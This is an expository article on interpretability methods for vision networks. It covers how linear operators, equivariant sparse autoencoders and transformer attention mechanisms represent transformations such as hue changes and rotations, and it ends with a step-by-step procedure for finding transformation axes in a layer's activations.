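A linear operator can fail to predict how a transformation changes a layer's activations even when the layer keeps all the relevant information. Suppose a layer represents hue h as (cos h, sin h, cos 2h). The first two coordinates determine the hue completely, so a probe could read it without error. But changing the hue by 45° turns the third coordinate into −sin 2h, which is uncorrelated with all three original coordinates over the full circle, so no linear map can predict any of it. Adding sin 2h as a fourth coordinate fixes this, because a change in hue then rotates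 (cos h, sin h) and (cos 2h, sin 2h) each in its own plane. A successful probe for hue therefore doesn't establish that the layer has a linear rule for changing hue.

### The hue circle in trained networks

Sun looked for such planes by rendering simple shapes at closely spaced hues and recording activations in pretrained vision networks. For each shape, the first two harmonics accounted for 84–88% of the variation around the hue circle. Each harmonic lies in a plane, and these planes were nearly the same for different shapes, with a cosine of at least 0.96 between them (an angle of about 16° at most). The shapes therefore share transformation axes for hue, but the size of the loop depended on the shape, so the same change of hue moves activations by different amounts for different shapes.

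Training did not create most of this structure. An untrained network scored 0.976 on a measure of how well the orbit kept the form of a rotation, while a trained one scored 0.868. Raw pixels already trace a similar loop, because changing a colour's hue moves its red, green and blue values through a cycle. A rotation-like orbit is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a concept, unless it differs from the orbits in the pixels and in an untrained network.

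From a fixed starting hue, the best formula predicted activations at other hues with a relative squared error of 0.17–0.40%, about 7 to 17 times lower than the error from copying the starting activations. Copying itself had an error of only a few percent, because hue changes little of the activation vector. Prediction was harder from starting states that were not in the fit. At the five sites tested, the best single operator did worse than copying. Operators fitted to separate 40° arcs did 1.6 to 16 times better than copying, so shared planes do not guarantee that one matrix works everywhere.

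To measure the effect on later layers, Sun used the score

T = 1 − (average output error with the operator) / (average output error with no change).

A score of 1 means the output matches the output for the recoloured image, and 0 means the operator is no better than doing nothing. In an early layer of a small convolutional network, a single operator for a 90° change scored 0.51, two 45° steps scored 0.47 and four 22.5° steps scored 0.45. For blurring, the score fell from 0.76 with a single operator to 0.48 with eight steps. Agreement between different sequences of steps does not show that they are accurate, since operators that do nothing also give perfect agreement, and the family of operators with the most agreement in Sun's tests was the least accurate.

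The score for a single linear operator declined with depth in all four pretrained networks, for both hue and blurring. In ResNet-50, the hue score fell from 0.60 to 0.10. The lower score means that one linear map captures less of how activations change with hue, but deep layers may still contain information about hue.

A geometric score can be badly misleading. On a measure that projects an operator's effect onto the true change, a random rotation of activation space scored best at 15 of 42 sites. Its T was negative at all 15, meaning it was worse than doing nothing. In an object detector, none of the detections it produced matched those for truly recoloured images. The projection ignores movement at right angles to the true change, so an operator can score well while scattering the activations in every other direction.

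Sun also trained a small encoder to convert activations into six numbers, and fixed in advance how those numbers change with hue. Two stay the same, two rotate with the hue and two rotate twice as fast. On unseen shapes, the median error in reading the hue was 3.4°. It rose to 8.0° for regions of real photographs with one dominant hue, and the largest errors were for colours close to grey or black. This is good evidence that the activations contain hue in a form that transfers to new shapes. But the encoder learned from labelled hues, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the network uses these six numbers.

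### Sparse autoencoders with a built-in transformation

An ordinary SAE may need a separate feature for the same object at every orientation. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by assuming that a transformation leaves the feature activations zᵢ unchanged and moves all the feature directions dᵢ together:

φ(gx) = Σ zᵢ(x) ρ(g)dᵢ.

They train the two parts separately. In one version, the SAE receives the activations for a rotated image and has to rebuild those for the original, by minimising ‖φ(x) − SAE(φ(gx))‖². A matrix M learns the effect of one step by minimising

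‖φ(gᵖx) − Mᵖφ(x)‖²

for every number of steps p. For quarter turns, this includes the requirement that four steps return the activations to where they started.

The experiments used artificial pictures of shapes, 10,000 galaxy images and about 42,000 images of blood cells. The table shows how much of the variance in the activations for images rotated by quarter turns Erdogan and Lucic could explain with no operator and with M. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the remaining variance that M explains.

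| Network and images | Explained with no operator | Explained with M | Share of the rest removed by M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, shapes | 18% | 99% | 99% |
| Fully connected, shapes | 67% | 100% | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 95% | 98% | 62% |
| Convolutional, galaxies | 91% | 94% | 37% |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 78% | 88% | 48% |

A fixed matrix captures almost all of rotation's effect on activations in the two small networks trained on shapes, but only about a third to two-thirds of it in the larger networks. The high figures for the larger networks are partly due to how little their activations moved.

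Classifiers using the new SAEs' features were more accurate than those using ordinary SAEs' features, even though the new SAEs often reconstructed the activations less accurately. For the shapes, the 180 yes-or-no tasks included whether a shape was present and which way it was turned. For galaxies and blood cells, the correct class does not depend on orientation, so features that ignore orientation have a natural advantage. The method requires the investigator to know the transformation in advance, and the tests covered only quarter turns and flips. A turning head would need an operator that handles continuous amounts of rotation.

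### How a transformer can learn a symmetry

An operator describes what a transformation does to a layer, but not how the network produces that effect. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanisms behind such effects in small transformers that classified three-dimensional objects from sets of points. Each network had two blocks with one attention head each and was trained on a limited number of transformed copies of every object.

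The networks most easily learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Combinations of these were harder, and transformations that distort angles were hardest. For the three easy cases, the invariance also held for transformations larger than any in training.

The networks handle rotation, shifts and changes of scale through different mechanisms. Attention compares two points, xᵢ and xⱼ, through a score of the form xᵢᵀBxⱼ. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, so rotating the whole object doesn't change it. In the trained networks, attention patterns stayed almost the same under rotation. For shifts, attention often concentrated on one landmark point, and its output tended to oppose the original coordinates, as it would if the network subtracted the landmark's position from them. A normalisation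 step removes most of the effect of scale.

The first two mechanisms depend on relationships between points. An investigator who looked only at which objects activate each unit would see the invariance but not what produces it. Similar attention patterns appeared in networks trained to predict the direction of an object's surface, a direction that must rotate with the object. Stable attention can therefore help produce equivariant outputs as well as invariant ones. Santos-Escriche and colleagues did not test images or intervene on the mechanisms, so it remains open whether vision transformers handle changes of viewpoint this way.

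### A procedure for finding transformation axes

None of these studies covers every stage from measurement to intervention for a turning head, but an investigator could combine their methods to do so.

The investigator first chooses one transformation and applies it in known amounts to many objects, holding out some objects and some amounts for testing. Rendered scenes are best because the investigator can control everything else in them. When a head turns under a fixed lamp, for example, its shading also changes, so the fitted axis may mix viewpoint with lighting. Rotating a photograph by anything other than a multiple of 90° slightly blurs it, so the investigator should measure how much the blur alone changes the pixels. The transformation must also apply to every object, so grey objects can't be used to study changes in hue.

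The next step is to measure the orbit's dimension. Subtracting each object's average activation vector leaves only the variation caused by the transformation, and principal component analysis then gives the number of dimensions that account for, say, 90% of it. A straight path spans one dimension and a round loop spans two. But nine views of one object span at most eight dimensions after the subtraction, so a low count may reflect sparse sampling. A high count can also come from a single concept, because narrowly tuned units bend a single loop through many dimensions. Repeating the measurement on raw pixels and on an untrained network shows how much of the structure comes from training.

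To separate what moves from what stays fixed, let φ̄ₒ be the average activation vector for object o and φ̄ the average over all objects. The investigator calculates two matrices:

W = average of (φ − φ̄ₒ)(φ − φ̄ₒ)ᵀ over all images

B = average of (φ̄ₒ − φ̄)(φ̄ₒ − φ̄)ᵀ over all objects

The main eigenvectors of W span the subspace in which the transformation moves activations. An invariant axis is a direction v for which vᵀBv is large and vᵀWv is close to zero. In the toy layer, the calculation recovers the viewpoint and identity directions exactly, using only information about which photographs show the same person.

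With real layers, this step can produce false invariance. Twenty people, each seen in nine views, span at most 160 dimensions of movement. In a layer with 512 units, at least 352 dimensions would therefore look perfectly fixed, even if the layer had no invariance at all. This mistake can be detected only by testing on new people. A fitted operator needs the same test: it should predict the activations of new people better than copying does, and better than an operator fitted to mismatched pairs of images.

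To compare the moving subspace with the unit basis, let P be the matrix that projects activation vectors onto the subspace. The diagonal entry Pᵢᵢ is the share of unit i's axis that lies in the subspace. If the subspace lines up with units, the entries are close to 0 or 1. For the toy layer's viewpoint direction they are 0.64 and 0.36, so both units are mixed. The same calculation works for the invariant axes. However, eight units that each prefer a different angle on a loop can all have an entry of 0.25, and so can eight units with no clear preference. Plotting each unit's activation against the angle for several objects shows whether the units are a family of detectors or an arbitrary mixture.

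Finally, the investigator applies the operator to the activations for a front view and uses the score T to compare the resulting output with the output for an actual turned head. A random operator serves as the control. The investigator needs an output that changes when the head turns. A network that recognises faces well gives nearly the same answer for both views, so that answer cannot show whether a viewpoint operator works.
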